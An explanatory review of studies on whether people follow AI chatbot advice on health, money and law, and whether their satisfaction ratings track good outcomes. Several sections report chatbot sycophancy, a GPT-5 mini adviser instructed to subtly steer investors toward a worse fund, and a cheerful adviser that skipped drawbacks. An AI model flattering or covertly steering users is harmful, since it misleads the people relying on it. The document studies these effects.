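*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that researchers led by the UK government's AI Security Institute ran with 2,302 British adults. Each participant chose a topic (health, careers or relationships), answered questions about it, and then talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned people to nine conditions. In eight of them, the chatbot gave advice on the chosen topic. Its instructions varied in whether they stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete steps, and whether they included personal information about the participant. In the ninth, people talked about a hobby or interest instead. About 95% of participants answered more questions two to three weeks later.

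By then, 75.6% of the people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. The hobby group had advice to follow because GPT-4o tends to make suggestions whatever the topic. Giving the chatbot personal information raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, while the other two instructions made no reliable difference.

The researchers measured well-being by combining ten questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms, work and social life into one score. Right after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03), perhaps because talking about hobbies had briefly cheered people up. Two to three weeks later the difference was −0.02 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04), so the advice had no detectable lasting effect. In each group, depression or anxiety had clearly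 worsened for roughly 6% to 8% of people.

The table compares people who said they had followed the advice with others in the same group who said they had not.

| | Personal advice | Hobby chat |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had followed the advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| Followers' higher rating of the advice (five-point scale) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Followers' larger gain in well-being after 2–3 weeks | 0.11 | 0.17 |

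The rating in the table comes from the follow-up, when the researchers asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" In the advice groups, people who had followed the advice answered about one point higher than those who hadn't. The difference was almost the same among people who had talked about hobbies, so it doesn't show that the advice worked. Some people may be inclined both to act on suggestions and to say that they helped. The wording may also have contributed, since people who had followed no advice could hardly say that following it had made them feel better. So even a rating given weeks later, by people who have tried the advice, needs a comparison group.

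The followers' larger gains in well-being are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Luettgau and colleagues point out that people who were ready to change their lives may have been more likely both to follow the advice and to feel better anyway. The lower death rate among the patients who faithfully took a placebo is a more extreme example of the same problem.

The trial could have missed a small benefit from following the advice. Only about 16 more people in every 100 followed advice in the advice groups than in the hobby group. If following it caused the 0.11 gain in the table, the extra followers would have raised the average by only 0.16 × 0.11, or about 0.02, which is too little for the trial to detect. But if advice about people's problems had helped them much more than advice about their hobbies, the advice groups should have fared better than the hobby group, and they did not.

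Participants followed advice that an AI judge classed as high-stakes more than 60% of the time, and the stakes did not reliably predict whether they followed advice. Ideally, they would have been more cautious about advice that could do more harm.

Little of the advice in this trial seems to have been dangerous. A separate AI model checked every reply and had GPT-4o replace any that looked harmful. The researchers later judged that 0.09% of replies might have contained harmful advice, and that 22 participants would have seen at least one such reply without the filter. The results apply to a filtered chatbot that people used once, mostly for everyday problems.

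### Length, flattery and influence

Luettgau and colleagues looked at how length and warmth related to people's behavior, but did not randomize either. GPT-4o's replies were longer in the advice groups than in the hobby group, especially when its instructions combined safety, concrete steps and personal information. Those instructions also changed the content of the replies, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length. GPT-4o's average message length did not differ between people who followed the advice and people who didn't.

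People were more likely to follow the chatbot's advice when a larger share of its messages contained advice. This is consistent with adding content having a different effect from adding words, although people who were keen to change may simply have asked for more suggestions.

The closest measure of warmth was an AI judge's score for sycophancy, which overall did not predict whether people followed the advice. When the researchers split the score into its parts, people were more likely to follow the advice when the chatbot flattered them more or sought their approval more. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and testing several parts raises the odds of a chance result. It is also unclear which caused which, because an enthusiastic user may draw more compliments from a chatbot.

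Participants had also rated the advice straight after the conversation, including how concrete, safe and valuable it was. These ratings did not predict whether participants followed the advice once the researchers accounted for how strongly participants intended to follow it. Ratings may still matter indirectly, since people presumably intend to follow advice they value. Participants were somewhat more likely to follow advice that surprised them than advice they had expected.

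Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, compared AI and human advice on a decision about real money. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some decided alone. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

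| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average words from the adviser | 525 | 64.5 | – |
| Average length of conversation (minutes) | 4.1 | 5.2 | – |
| Advisers who affirmed what the person planned | 87% | 47% | – |
| Advisers who suggested a sum | 63.9% | 33.3% | – |
| Average sum suggested | £36.7 | £35.9 | – |
| Average donation | £25.8 | £28.3 | £30.4 |

The AI wrote about eight times as much as the human advisers, in less time. People rated it more rational (d = 0.98), more trustworthy (d = 0.92) and more convincing (d = 0.91), and its advice better in quality (d = 0.89). They also noticed that it agreed with them more (d = 0.63), but they don't seem to have minded, since people who saw more agreement from either kind of adviser thought that adviser less manipulative.

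Despite these ratings, donations did not differ significantly between the three groups. There was moderate evidence that the AI and human advisers led to equal donations, as the data were about five times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. The evidence of no difference was weaker when comparing the AI with no adviser, so the AI may have reduced donations slightly.

Some of the AI's lead in ratings may be deserved. There is no correct amount to donate, so a person who gave the same amount after talking to the AI may still have made a better-informed decision. The AI shared facts about the charity and gave reasons for its suggestions more often than the human advisers did. When they suggested a sum, the AI and the human advisers suggested almost the same one, so donations might have differed little even if everyone had followed the advice exactly. A choice between better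 and worse options, such as investment funds with different fees, would be a stronger test.

The suggestions may have been similar because the AI was agreeable. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation it suggested much less, apparently because it adapted to what people already wanted. The human advisers had less need to adapt, since they came from the same pool of participants as the people they advised. But they were not experts, so the experiment provides little evidence about how ChatGPT would compare with a professional.

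### Good advice that people do not use

Medical decisions can be judged better or worse. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a trial in which people in the UK imagined having the symptoms in one or two of ten scenarios written by doctors. They chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the fourth used any other help they would normally use at home. Most people in the fourth group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew.

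The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better at choosing a course of action than people without a chatbot, and they were worse at naming conditions. People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant one (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

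Much of the models' knowledge was lost in two steps.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Part of the loss occurred because people left out important details. In 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with only some of the information the model needed, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models could also be inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

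The rest of the loss occurred after the model had named the right condition. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions. A longer answer that lists more conditions is more likely to include the right one, but the reader still has to recognize it.

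The models date from 2024, and newer ones are much more capable. But better medical knowledge alone would not have closed most of the gap in naming conditions, because the 2024 models already named them well on their own. A newer model might help more by asking for missing details and saying clearly which possibility matters most. Tests with simulated patients may not show whether it does. In the study, AIs playing the patient named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants did with the same chatbots.

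Participants in this trial were not ill and made decisions about invented patients, so the trial cannot show what AI advice does to anyone's health. If they had had real symptoms, they might have described them more carefully or taken the advice more seriously, but they might also have been too frightened to think clearly.

### Six months with a mental health app

*The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) followed people with real symptoms for much longer. The researchers recruited 1,964 Mexican women with at least mild psychological distress and randomly gave half of them access to Mindsurf, an app that combines an AI chatbot with a mood diary, self-assessments and guided exercises. The app uses techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The other women waited six months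 for access.

Over the six months, women with access to the app scored 0.29 standard deviations better on a combined measure of depression, anxiety, stress and well-being, which is within the range of effects that studies of psychotherapy report. On average over the follow-up surveys, 50% of the women with access had at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with 62% of those still waiting for it. For anxiety, the figures were 34% and 43%. Severe depression and anxiety also became less common, so the app does not seem to have helped most women at the expense of those who were worst off.

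Women with access also reported sleeping about 10 minutes longer a night and missing 16% fewer days of work. They were 35% more likely to have seen a therapist in the past month, but this accounted for at most 5% of the improvement in mental health. Experts who forecast the results for the researchers expected less than half the benefit that the women reported in the first two months.

The women reported these outcomes themselves and knew whether they had the app, so some may have said they felt better because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it. To check for this, Angelucci and colleagues told a random subset of participants what they expected to find, which did not make the effects larger. The app also did not appear to help more among women who were especially inclined to give socially acceptable answers. These checks make it less likely that politeness explains the results,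 but they don't rule it out.

The benefits lasted after most of the women had stopped using the app. In the first week 82% of the women with access used it, but by the sixth month only about 10% did. On average, they used it for about four hours in total. At three months, the researchers randomly extended access for half of these women, who then used the app for an extra 68 minutes on average but gained no further benefit. The women may have learned habits that they could keep up without the app. Usage was therefore a poor measure of how much the app helped. Ratings may also be misleading, because people may rate a chatbot highly even if it doesn't help them.

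Several differences could explain why the app helped when 20 minutes with GPT-4o apparently did not. The Mexican women were distressed and had sought support, so they had more room to improve than a sample of the British public. They could return to the app whenever they needed it, and it taught specific techniques. Their comparison group was on a waiting list and had no app, while the British control group had an enjoyable conversation with the same AI. The advice might have looked better against a group that talked to nobody.

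The trial did not isolate the effect of the chatbot, its tone or the length of its replies. The women received the chatbot together with the exercises and the diary, and the researchers could not read the conversations.

### Satisfied patients without a comparison group

Google has tested a medical chatbot called AMIE with real patients at a Boston hospital's primary care clinic. It interviewed people up to five days before an urgent appointment, suggested possible diagnoses for them to discuss, and sent the clinician a transcript and summary. AMIE asks for missing details instead of relying on users to volunteer them, which might prevent some of the failures in the trial with invented scenarios.

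The results appeared in *The Lancet* in October 2026. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that 98 of the 114 people who enrolled completed both the chat and the appointment. A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one under the study's safety rules, but supervising physicians corrected or added to as many as six of the chats. Clinicians who had read the transcript found it helpful for preparing in 33 of 44 visits. Google's parent company paid for the study.

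*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the paper, reports that patients were highly satisfied and that their attitudes toward AI improved after the chat. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 88 of the 98 cases, and its top suggestion was right in 55.

Schaekermann (2026) announced the study's publication on Google's blog in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. This possibility is reasonable, but the study could not test it because every patient used AMIE. Showing an improvement would require comparing them with similar patients who saw their clinician without using AMIE, or who filled in an ordinary questionnaire beforehand.

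Several other things could have produced the high satisfaction. Patients rated the experience only after the supervising physician had talked to them, answered their concerns and corrected any mistakes from the chat, so some of the praise may have been for the doctor's attention. The patients were also volunteers, whom the researchers paid $25 or, later, $50 to take part. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study, but only 140 eligible patients agreed to join, and people who dislike chatbots may have been less likely to do so.

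Recovery would be just as hard to interpret. One patient finished the chat but missed the appointment because the symptoms had gone. Many minor illnesses get better on their own, so a study in which everyone used AMIE could make it look effective even if it did nothing.

The diagnostic results are more informative, but they also depend partly on the clinicians. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis. The clinicians who made those diagnoses had received AMIE's list before the visit, and some may have adopted its suggestions. The researchers who extracted the final diagnoses from the records did not see AMIE's output, but it could already have influenced the clinicians.

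In Brodeur and colleagues' one comparison with clinicians, physicians who were not told the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans against those of the clinicians who saw the patients. AMIE tended to list more diagnoses, so the researchers cut the lists to the same length to hide the source. The raters found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but they judged the clinicians' plans more practical and better value for money. This is a useful comparison of content at a similar length, but patients never saw AMIE's plans, so the ratings cannot show whether following them would have made anyone healthier.

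Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*, summarizes research by Cotte and colleagues on what patients intended to do, and what care they received, after using an AI tool to assess their symptoms. The tool reportedly made patients less uncertain and their use of health care more appropriate. That is closer to an outcome than a satisfaction score is. But patients can also change their plans because their symptoms change or because they talk to someone else, so without a comparison group, a change after using the tool does not show that the tool caused it.

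Google is also working on a larger study that could provide the missing comparison for medical chatbots. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes a partnership with Included Health, a US health care provider, to test AI in online appointments nationwide.

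## Does the financial adviser people prefer lead them to better choices?

The financial adviser people prefer does not reliably lead them to better choices. In an experiment where one of two funds was always the better buy, people were more satisfied with a chatbot's advice than with another person's, but they did not choose the better fund more often overall. The chatbot was more persuasive, which helped people when it promoted the better fund and harmed them when it promoted the worse one.

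Most financial advice is hard to judge, even years later. Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice* imagines Suzy, a 63-year-old retiree who asks a chatbot when to start taking Social Security, the US state pension. She gets a calm, well-organized answer telling her to claim now. The answer may have ignored that her spouse is younger and in poor health, which could change the best date. Suzy is unlikely to notice the omission, and whether waiting would have paid off depends partly on how long the two of them live.

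Some financial products, however, are worse than others in any market. If two funds track the same shares, investors in the one with higher fees end up with less whether the market rises or falls. Researchers can therefore tell who chose badly without waiting for the returns or asking how much risk each person wanted to take.

### Two funds with different fees

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested such a choice in an online experiment. Investors received 100 units of play money in each of six periods, with 400 units worth £1. They first decided how much to pay into an index fund every period, and the rest went into a savings account that earned no interest. After deciding, they saw the fees of two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final sum, while Provider B took 6 units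 and 3%.

If someone pays in x units each period, their final sum is proportional to (x − 2) × 0.91 with provider A and (x − 6) × 0.97 with provider B. Market returns multiply both by the same amount, so provider A is better for anyone paying in up to 66 units and provider B for anyone paying in 67 or more. The index rose by 30% or fell by 10% each period. The table gives the final sums, in units, for the best market, where it rose every period, and the worst, where it fell every period.

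| Payment each period | Provider | Index rises every time | Index falls every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | 573 | 146 |
| 40 | B | 547 | 139 |
| 100 | A | 1,479 | 376 |
| 100 | B | 1,512 | 385 |

A person who pays in 40 units does better with A in both markets, and a person who pays in 100 units does better with B. This is not obvious from the fees because each provider is cheaper in one respect.

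Some investors chose alone, and others could first exchange messages with an adviser, either a person or a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini. For each advised investor, the researchers randomly picked a fund for the adviser to promote. They instructed the chatbot to steer investors subtly toward that fund, and human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose it. In one version, the chatbot was presented as the bank's own, and investors knew that a participant playing the bank would receive a bonus that depended on their choice.

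Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. These are the percentages who chose it after receiving advice.

| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutrally presented | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Participant who worked as a financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

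The chatbot swayed investors more than ordinary participants did, both toward the better fund and toward the worse one. It is less certain that the chatbot was more persuasive than the professionals, because only 200 investors received professional advice and the difference was not significant when the adviser promoted the worse fund. Investors who knew that the bank had a financial interest were not noticeably more resistant to its chatbot.

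The researchers ran the groups on different days instead of assigning people to them at random, and the groups differed somewhat in age, occupation and region. Adjusting for such differences hardly changed the results. In every advised group, the fund to promote was chosen at random, so the gap between the two columns is solid evidence of how much each adviser influenced people.

Advice helped most where people chose badly on their own. Without advice, only 28.1% of those for whom provider A was better chose it, perhaps because they looked mainly at its high percentage fee. When the neutral chatbot promoted A, 74.4% chose it. But advice could also lead people away from a good choice. Among those for whom provider B was better, 87.7% chose it without advice, but only 48.4% did when the chatbot promoted A.

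The chatbot promoted the worse fund even though its model could identify the better one. When Greubel and colleagues gave the model 1,000 trial cases and asked for the better fund, it was right 99% of the time. A chatbot instructed to help would probably have improved most people's choices.

### Whether bad advice felt worse

Investors also rated their satisfaction with the advice from 1 to 5. Users of the neutral chatbot averaged 4.08 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one, a statistically significant difference. For the bank's chatbot, the averages were 3.98 and 3.76.

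People given bad advice were therefore a little less satisfied, perhaps because the arguments for the worse fund were weaker, or because the third or so who resisted the advice rated it low. Greubel and colleagues suggest that firms could check a chatbot's advice when satisfaction is unusually low. But the neutral chatbot's rating fell by only a third of a point when the share choosing the better fund fell by 53 percentage points. A firm that saw only the 3.75 rating might not suspect that most of those customers had chosen the worse fund.

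Satisfaction was an even worse guide for comparing the chatbot with human advisers. The second row of this table shows the average of the results for good and bad advice, weighted equally.

| | Neutral chatbot | Bank's chatbot | Another participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction (1–5) | 3.93 | 3.87 | 3.55 |
| Chose the better fund | 61% | 63% | 64% |

Investors were about 0.3 to 0.4 points more satisfied with the chatbots than with human advisers, who were other participants, but they made no better choices with the chatbots than with human advisers or no advice. Even the chatbots that promoted the worse fund got higher ratings than the average human adviser, although about half of the human advisers promoted the better fund. If advice is judged by the choice of fund, the chatbots' entire lead in satisfaction was rating inflation.

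That conclusion depends on the experiment's even split between good and bad advice. If every adviser had promoted the better fund, the chatbots' users would have chosen better than the human advisers' clients, and some of the extra satisfaction would have been deserved. The chatbots may also have been quicker or more pleasant to deal with, which is a benefit even if it earns the investor no money.

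### Why the chatbot persuaded more people

The chatbot's instructions limited each reply to three short, friendly sentences. Its advice still tended to be longer than the human advisers', even though investors usually sent only one message to either.

Length does not seem to explain why the chatbot was more persuasive. Across the conversations, the number of words in the advice did not predict whether the investor chose the promoted fund. Among human advisers, longer advice was associated with slightly less success. In the conversations whose language the researchers could analyze, the chatbot succeeded 12.2 percentage points more often than human advisers. After they adjusted for word count, tone and other features of the wording, its lead was 14.4 points.

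Positive language was associated with success, but human advisers used more of it on average, so it can't explain the chatbot's lead either. The chatbot mentioned fees in 90.8% of conversations, compared with 80.5% for the human advisers, who were more likely to use other arguments. Some advisers cited risk, which should not have mattered because both funds tracked the same index. Differences in the kinds of arguments used explained almost none of the chatbot's lead.

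Persuasiveness did explain much of the chatbot's lead. The researchers had GPT-5 mini score each conversation for persuasiveness from 1 to 9, without telling it who the adviser was. The chatbot averaged 6.22 and the human advisers 4.73, and adjusting for this score alone reduced the chatbot's lead to 2.2 points. A model might give higher scores to writing like its own, but scores from a different company's model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar results. Still, the scores don't show what made the advice persuasive. The researchers also didn't randomly vary the length or tone of the advice, so either could have had an effect that these comparisons missed.

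### A cheerful adviser

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) varied the adviser's manner. Participants played investors described in short texts, such as a cautious one who wanted regular dividends. A chatbot asked about their preferences and then discussed four companies with them, one at a time. Participants ranked the companies by how much they wanted to invest, and the researchers measured how closely each ranking correlated with a financial expert's, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relationship.

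In one experiment, 31 people tried two versions of the chatbot. The researchers instructed one to be extroverted and agreeable, and the other to be conscientious and less agreeable.

| | Extroverted | Conscientious | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the expert's ranking | 0.12 | 0.26 | Not reported |
| Intention to use the adviser (1–7) | 5.46 | 4.89 | 0.005 |
| Overall satisfaction (1–7) | 5.58 | 5.27 | 0.179 |
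| Emotional trust (1–7) | 5.15 | 5.04 | 0.600 |

People were more willing to use the extroverted adviser again, although their rankings agreed less with the expert's after talking to it. According to the paper's abstract, people were also more satisfied with it and trusted it more, but the detailed results only partly support this. The difference in satisfaction was not statistically significant, and the difference in trust was significant only among people whose preferences both versions of the adviser had mostly understood (5.24 against 4.71, p = 0.034).

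The evidence that the extroverted adviser led to worse choices is also weak. With only four companies to rank, swapping two adjacent companies in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. The average gap between the advisers was smaller, at 0.14, and came from a small sample. The chatbot also ran on Llama-3.1 8B, a small model even at the time of the study, and a stronger model might have kept its advice accurate while sounding cheerful.

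The conversations do suggest how a cheerful manner could do harm. Takayanagi and colleagues found that the extroverted adviser used more positive words, concentrated on an investment's attractions and overlooked serious drawbacks, while the conscientious one gave a more balanced view. So the two advisers differed in content as well as manner, much like the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm.

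A second experiment, with 29 other people, shows more clearly that ratings can fail to track the quality of advice. It compared a chatbot that used what it had learned about people's preferences with one that had no information about them. Agreement with the expert averaged 0.31 with the personalized chatbot and 0.11 with the other. Yet people rated the two chatbots almost the same for understanding their needs (5.72 out of 7 for the personalized one and 5.76 for the other). They rated the personalized chatbot higher for providing the financial knowledge they needed (5.97 against 5.52), but not significantly higher for satisfaction or trust.

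Personalization helped only when the chatbot had captured more than half of a participant's preferences. Agreement averaged 0.48 in those cases and −0.23 in the others, where participants tended to favor the wrong companies. Some of the chatbot's failures began with participants confusing terms such as "growth stock" and "value stock", and these participants might have ranked the companies badly with any adviser.

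### The same advice in three styles

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, tested whether style alone changes how people rate advice. They wrote advice for eight situations, such as paying off expensive debt, in the styles of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and a member of an online forum. All three versions had the same facts, figures, main reasoning and recommendation, and were similar in length. The AI version was neutral and analytical, the planner's was professional and organized around principles, and the forum member's was informal and drew on personal experience.

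The researchers asked 285 US adults to rate the advice on ten seven-point scales. Readers preferred the planner's style to the AI's on nine. They rated it 0.26 points higher for overall quality (d = 0.27), 0.24 higher for trust and 0.23 higher for willingness to follow it. They also thought following it was less likely to put the person at financial risk, although the recommendation was the same. When the researchers didn't say where the advice came from, readers still preferred the planner's style on eight scales.

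The planner's style may have had a real advantage, because readers found it easier to follow (d = 0.47) and people who understand advice better are less likely to make mistakes in carrying it out. But ease of reading can't fully explain why readers preferred it. They found the forum style at least as easy to follow, yet they thought its author less knowledgeable and did not rate its overall quality any higher than the AI's.

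AI-style advice also scored 0.40 points higher for quality when the researchers attributed it to a planner or a forum member than when they gave no source. A firm could therefore raise its ratings by changing the wording of its advice or the name on it, without changing the recommendation.

The styles differed in many ways at once, so the experiment can't identify which feature readers liked. It also provides little evidence about warmth, because the AI and planner versions both avoided emotional language. And since participants made no financial decisions, the experiment shows how style affects ratings but not whether it affects what people do with their money.

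### Correcting mistaken beliefs

A persuasive chatbot can be useful if it persuades people of something true. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) asked participants to rate their agreement with ten common financial misconceptions, such as the idea that past performance reliably predicts future returns, on a scale from −100 to 100. GPT-4o then discussed with each participant the misconception they believed most strongly, using explanations the researchers had collected from finance professors.

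In the first experiment, belief in the misconception fell by about 30 points more than belief in a neutral statement that participants had also discussed with a chatbot. Their belief in the misconception was still weaker ten days later. On average, though, they had moved toward having no opinion instead of rejecting it.

The second experiment compared a chatbot told to correct the misconception with one told only to discuss it. Other participants wrote down their own reasons for the belief or did an unrelated task.

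| | Effect on belief, compared with the unrelated task | Belief strengthened by at least 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot told to correct | 49 points weaker | About 8% |
| Chatbot told only to discuss | No significant effect | 27.6% |
| Writing down own reasons | No significant effect | About 20% |
| Unrelated task | – | 10.8% |

A chatbot that only discussed the misconception therefore didn't correct it on average, and made some people more convinced. One reason may be that GPT-4o was inconsistent. When the researchers repeatedly asked whether it agreed with the misconceptions, its average answer leaned toward agreement for several of them. Zaino reports in *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* that Eric So, one of the researchers, also blames the sycophancy of ordinary chatbots.

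The instruction to correct people may not account for the whole 49-point effect, because only the chatbot given that instruction held a conversation of several turns, and the extra discussion could have contributed. The researchers also excluded people who didn't stay on topic, but only from that chatbot's group, leaving 76% of its participants compared with at least 95% in the other groups. If the excluded people were harder to persuade, the 49-point figure is too high.

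In the third experiment, the chatbot either matched its explanations to how much participants said they knew about finance, or made them much simpler or more complex. Matched explanations weakened the misconception by 54 points. Explanations that were too simple weakened it by about 29 points less, and the chatbot also seemed less convincing, competent and useful to the people who received them. More complex explanations worked about as well as matched ones.

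In this study, people gave lower ratings to the version that helped them less, so ratings were informative, as one would expect when all the advice is correct. But Ross and colleagues measured only what people said they believed, and someone who no longer thinks past returns predict future ones may still buy last year's best fund.

### A lifetime of following AI advice

If people did act on AI advice, many would probably manage their money better than they do now. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 US adults to write requests for advice on spending and investing. They then simulated 1,000 people who asked GPT-5.2 for advice every year from age 22 and always followed it. A computer model of the economy supplied their pay, job losses and investment returns.

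One simulated 22-year-old earned $29,480 and had no savings. GPT-5.2 suggested building an emergency fund, saving 15% to 30% of income and buying a cheap, diversified fund. A second AI model converted this advice into $6,633 of savings for the year, with $1,000 in safe assets and the rest in shares. The researchers then updated the person's income and savings for the next simulated year and asked for advice again.

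The advice was fairly thorough despite a 200-word limit per answer. Only 6% of people had mentioned having cash available, but 83% of the answers covered it, mostly by recommending an emergency fund. That is an advantage for people who don't know what to ask.

The simulated people also ended up in a stronger financial position than the survey's respondents. A third of the respondents owned no shares, while over 99% of the simulated people invested in them. More than a fifth of respondents in every age group had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, but almost all the simulated people had more than that by about age 30.

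Some of the advice was crude. Simulated people who followed it cut their spending by about half when they lost their jobs, even though they had savings. In retirement they usually withdrew no more than 4% of their wealth a year, and so spent less than they could have afforded. A detailed request written by the researchers produced better advice on both points. Among ordinary users' requests, those from people who had never used AI for financial advice led to 5.7% less wealth at age 60 than those from people who had.

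The comparison with real people probably makes the AI's advice look better than it is. The simulated people followed every recommendation, and may have saved more than the advice required. The $6,633 is 22.5% of the 22-year-old's income, the midpoint of the suggested range. But GPT-5.2 also said that even $50 to $200 a month would be fine, or $600 to $2,400 a year, and someone on a low income might well choose that smaller amount. The real respondents may have saved little because of debts or unexpected bills, problems that better advice would not necessarily have solved.

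### Advice to real customers

Studies of real customers could show whether people follow such advice with their own money. Greubel and colleagues cite a 2026 field experiment by Yang and colleagues on investment decisions, in which adding a human adviser to AI-generated advice made customers more willing to follow it. They also cite a large field study from 2012 as evidence that few retail investors take up unbiased advice. Choukhmane and colleagues cite earlier research in which robo-advisers, services that choose investments automatically, helped people make better decisions. But a robo-adviser can make the trades itself, which a chatbot usually leaves to the customer.

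A chatbot might still reach people who avoid human advisers. Zaino describes research by So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang in which participants considered human advisers more competent than AI. Participants were willing to tell a human adviser about money problems caused by a medical emergency, but less willing if the cause was frivolous spending. According to Zaino, people find it easier to admit such spending to an AI, which could make its advice more useful to them.

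## What is known about the results of AI legal advice?

Nobody seems to have completed a trial that gave people AI legal advice and followed their cases to the end. Lay people say they would act on such advice. Many more Americans have sued without a lawyer since ChatGPT's release, but court records don't show that those who use AI win more often. Trials of human legal help suggest that good information is sometimes not enough, because people also have to use it in court or against an opponent.

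### Advice from lawyers and from ChatGPT

*Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) found that people in the UK were more willing to act on legal advice from ChatGPT than from lawyers, although the lawyers' answers were longer. The researchers prepared 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, answered all of them, and three lawyers each answered the six in their specialty. Participants read nine answers from each source and rated how confident they would feel acting on them, from 1 to 9.

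| | ChatGPT | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Confidence, source hidden, repeat experiment (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Confidence, source shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Average words | 124 | 170 |
| Reading difficulty (LIX score, higher is harder) | 72 | 57 |

ChatGPT's lead was statistically significant in both experiments that hid the source, but not when participants knew who had written each answer. In a third experiment, 110 other people tried to identify the source and did only a little better than chance, with a 59% probability of telling a lawyer's answer from ChatGPT's.

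Length can't explain the preference for ChatGPT, since the lawyers' answers were over a third longer on average. Simple language can't explain it either, since ChatGPT's answers were harder to read by the LIX formula, which rates text as "difficult" from 50 and "very difficult" from 60. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality, or that ChatGPT sounded more certain than the lawyers, who tend to hedge. They didn't measure warmth, but the ChatGPT answers they printed are formal.

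The researchers also didn't check whether the advice was right, and some of the paired answers disagree. In one case, a person was building a metal fence, but the council had insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT advised complying to avoid a fine. The lawyer said that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its color or material, unless the property is a listed building or in a protected area. If the lawyer was right, someone who trusted ChatGPT might have given up a fence they were entitled to build.

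The lawyers' longer answers were not always more complete. In one, about a landlord's "no pets" clause, the lawyer announced two legal arguments but gave only the first. ChatGPT, asked the same question, suggested contacting a housing charity, which the lawyer did not.

### What a tenant needs to know

Leaving out one step can lose a legal case that the person would otherwise have won. Suppose a landlord sues to evict a tenant for unpaid rent, but the tenant has a receipt. In this invented case, the court requires an answer form by June 10 and holds a hearing on June 20. A complete reply needs only 40 words:

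"File the court's answer form by June 10. Write on it that you paid the rent, and attach a copy of the receipt. Go to the hearing on June 20 with the original, even if your landlord says you don't have to."

| If the reply leaves out | What could happen |
|---|---|
| The deadline | The tenant files late, after the court has ruled for the landlord |
| The form | The tenant explains everything to the landlord and nothing to the court |
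| The defense | The tenant attends without the receipt, but the judge may still ask about payment |
| The hearing | The tenant stays at home and loses, despite having a good defense |

A tenant who doesn't know about the hearing will probably lose, however kind or detailed the rest of the reply is. Missing the deadline for a written answer, where the court requires one, can be just as damaging. A reply that leaves out the defense is also a serious failure, but a tenant who goes to the hearing still has a chance to raise it. A warm reply might give a frightened tenant the courage to go to court, but it might also do harm by assuring them that the receipt settles the matter.

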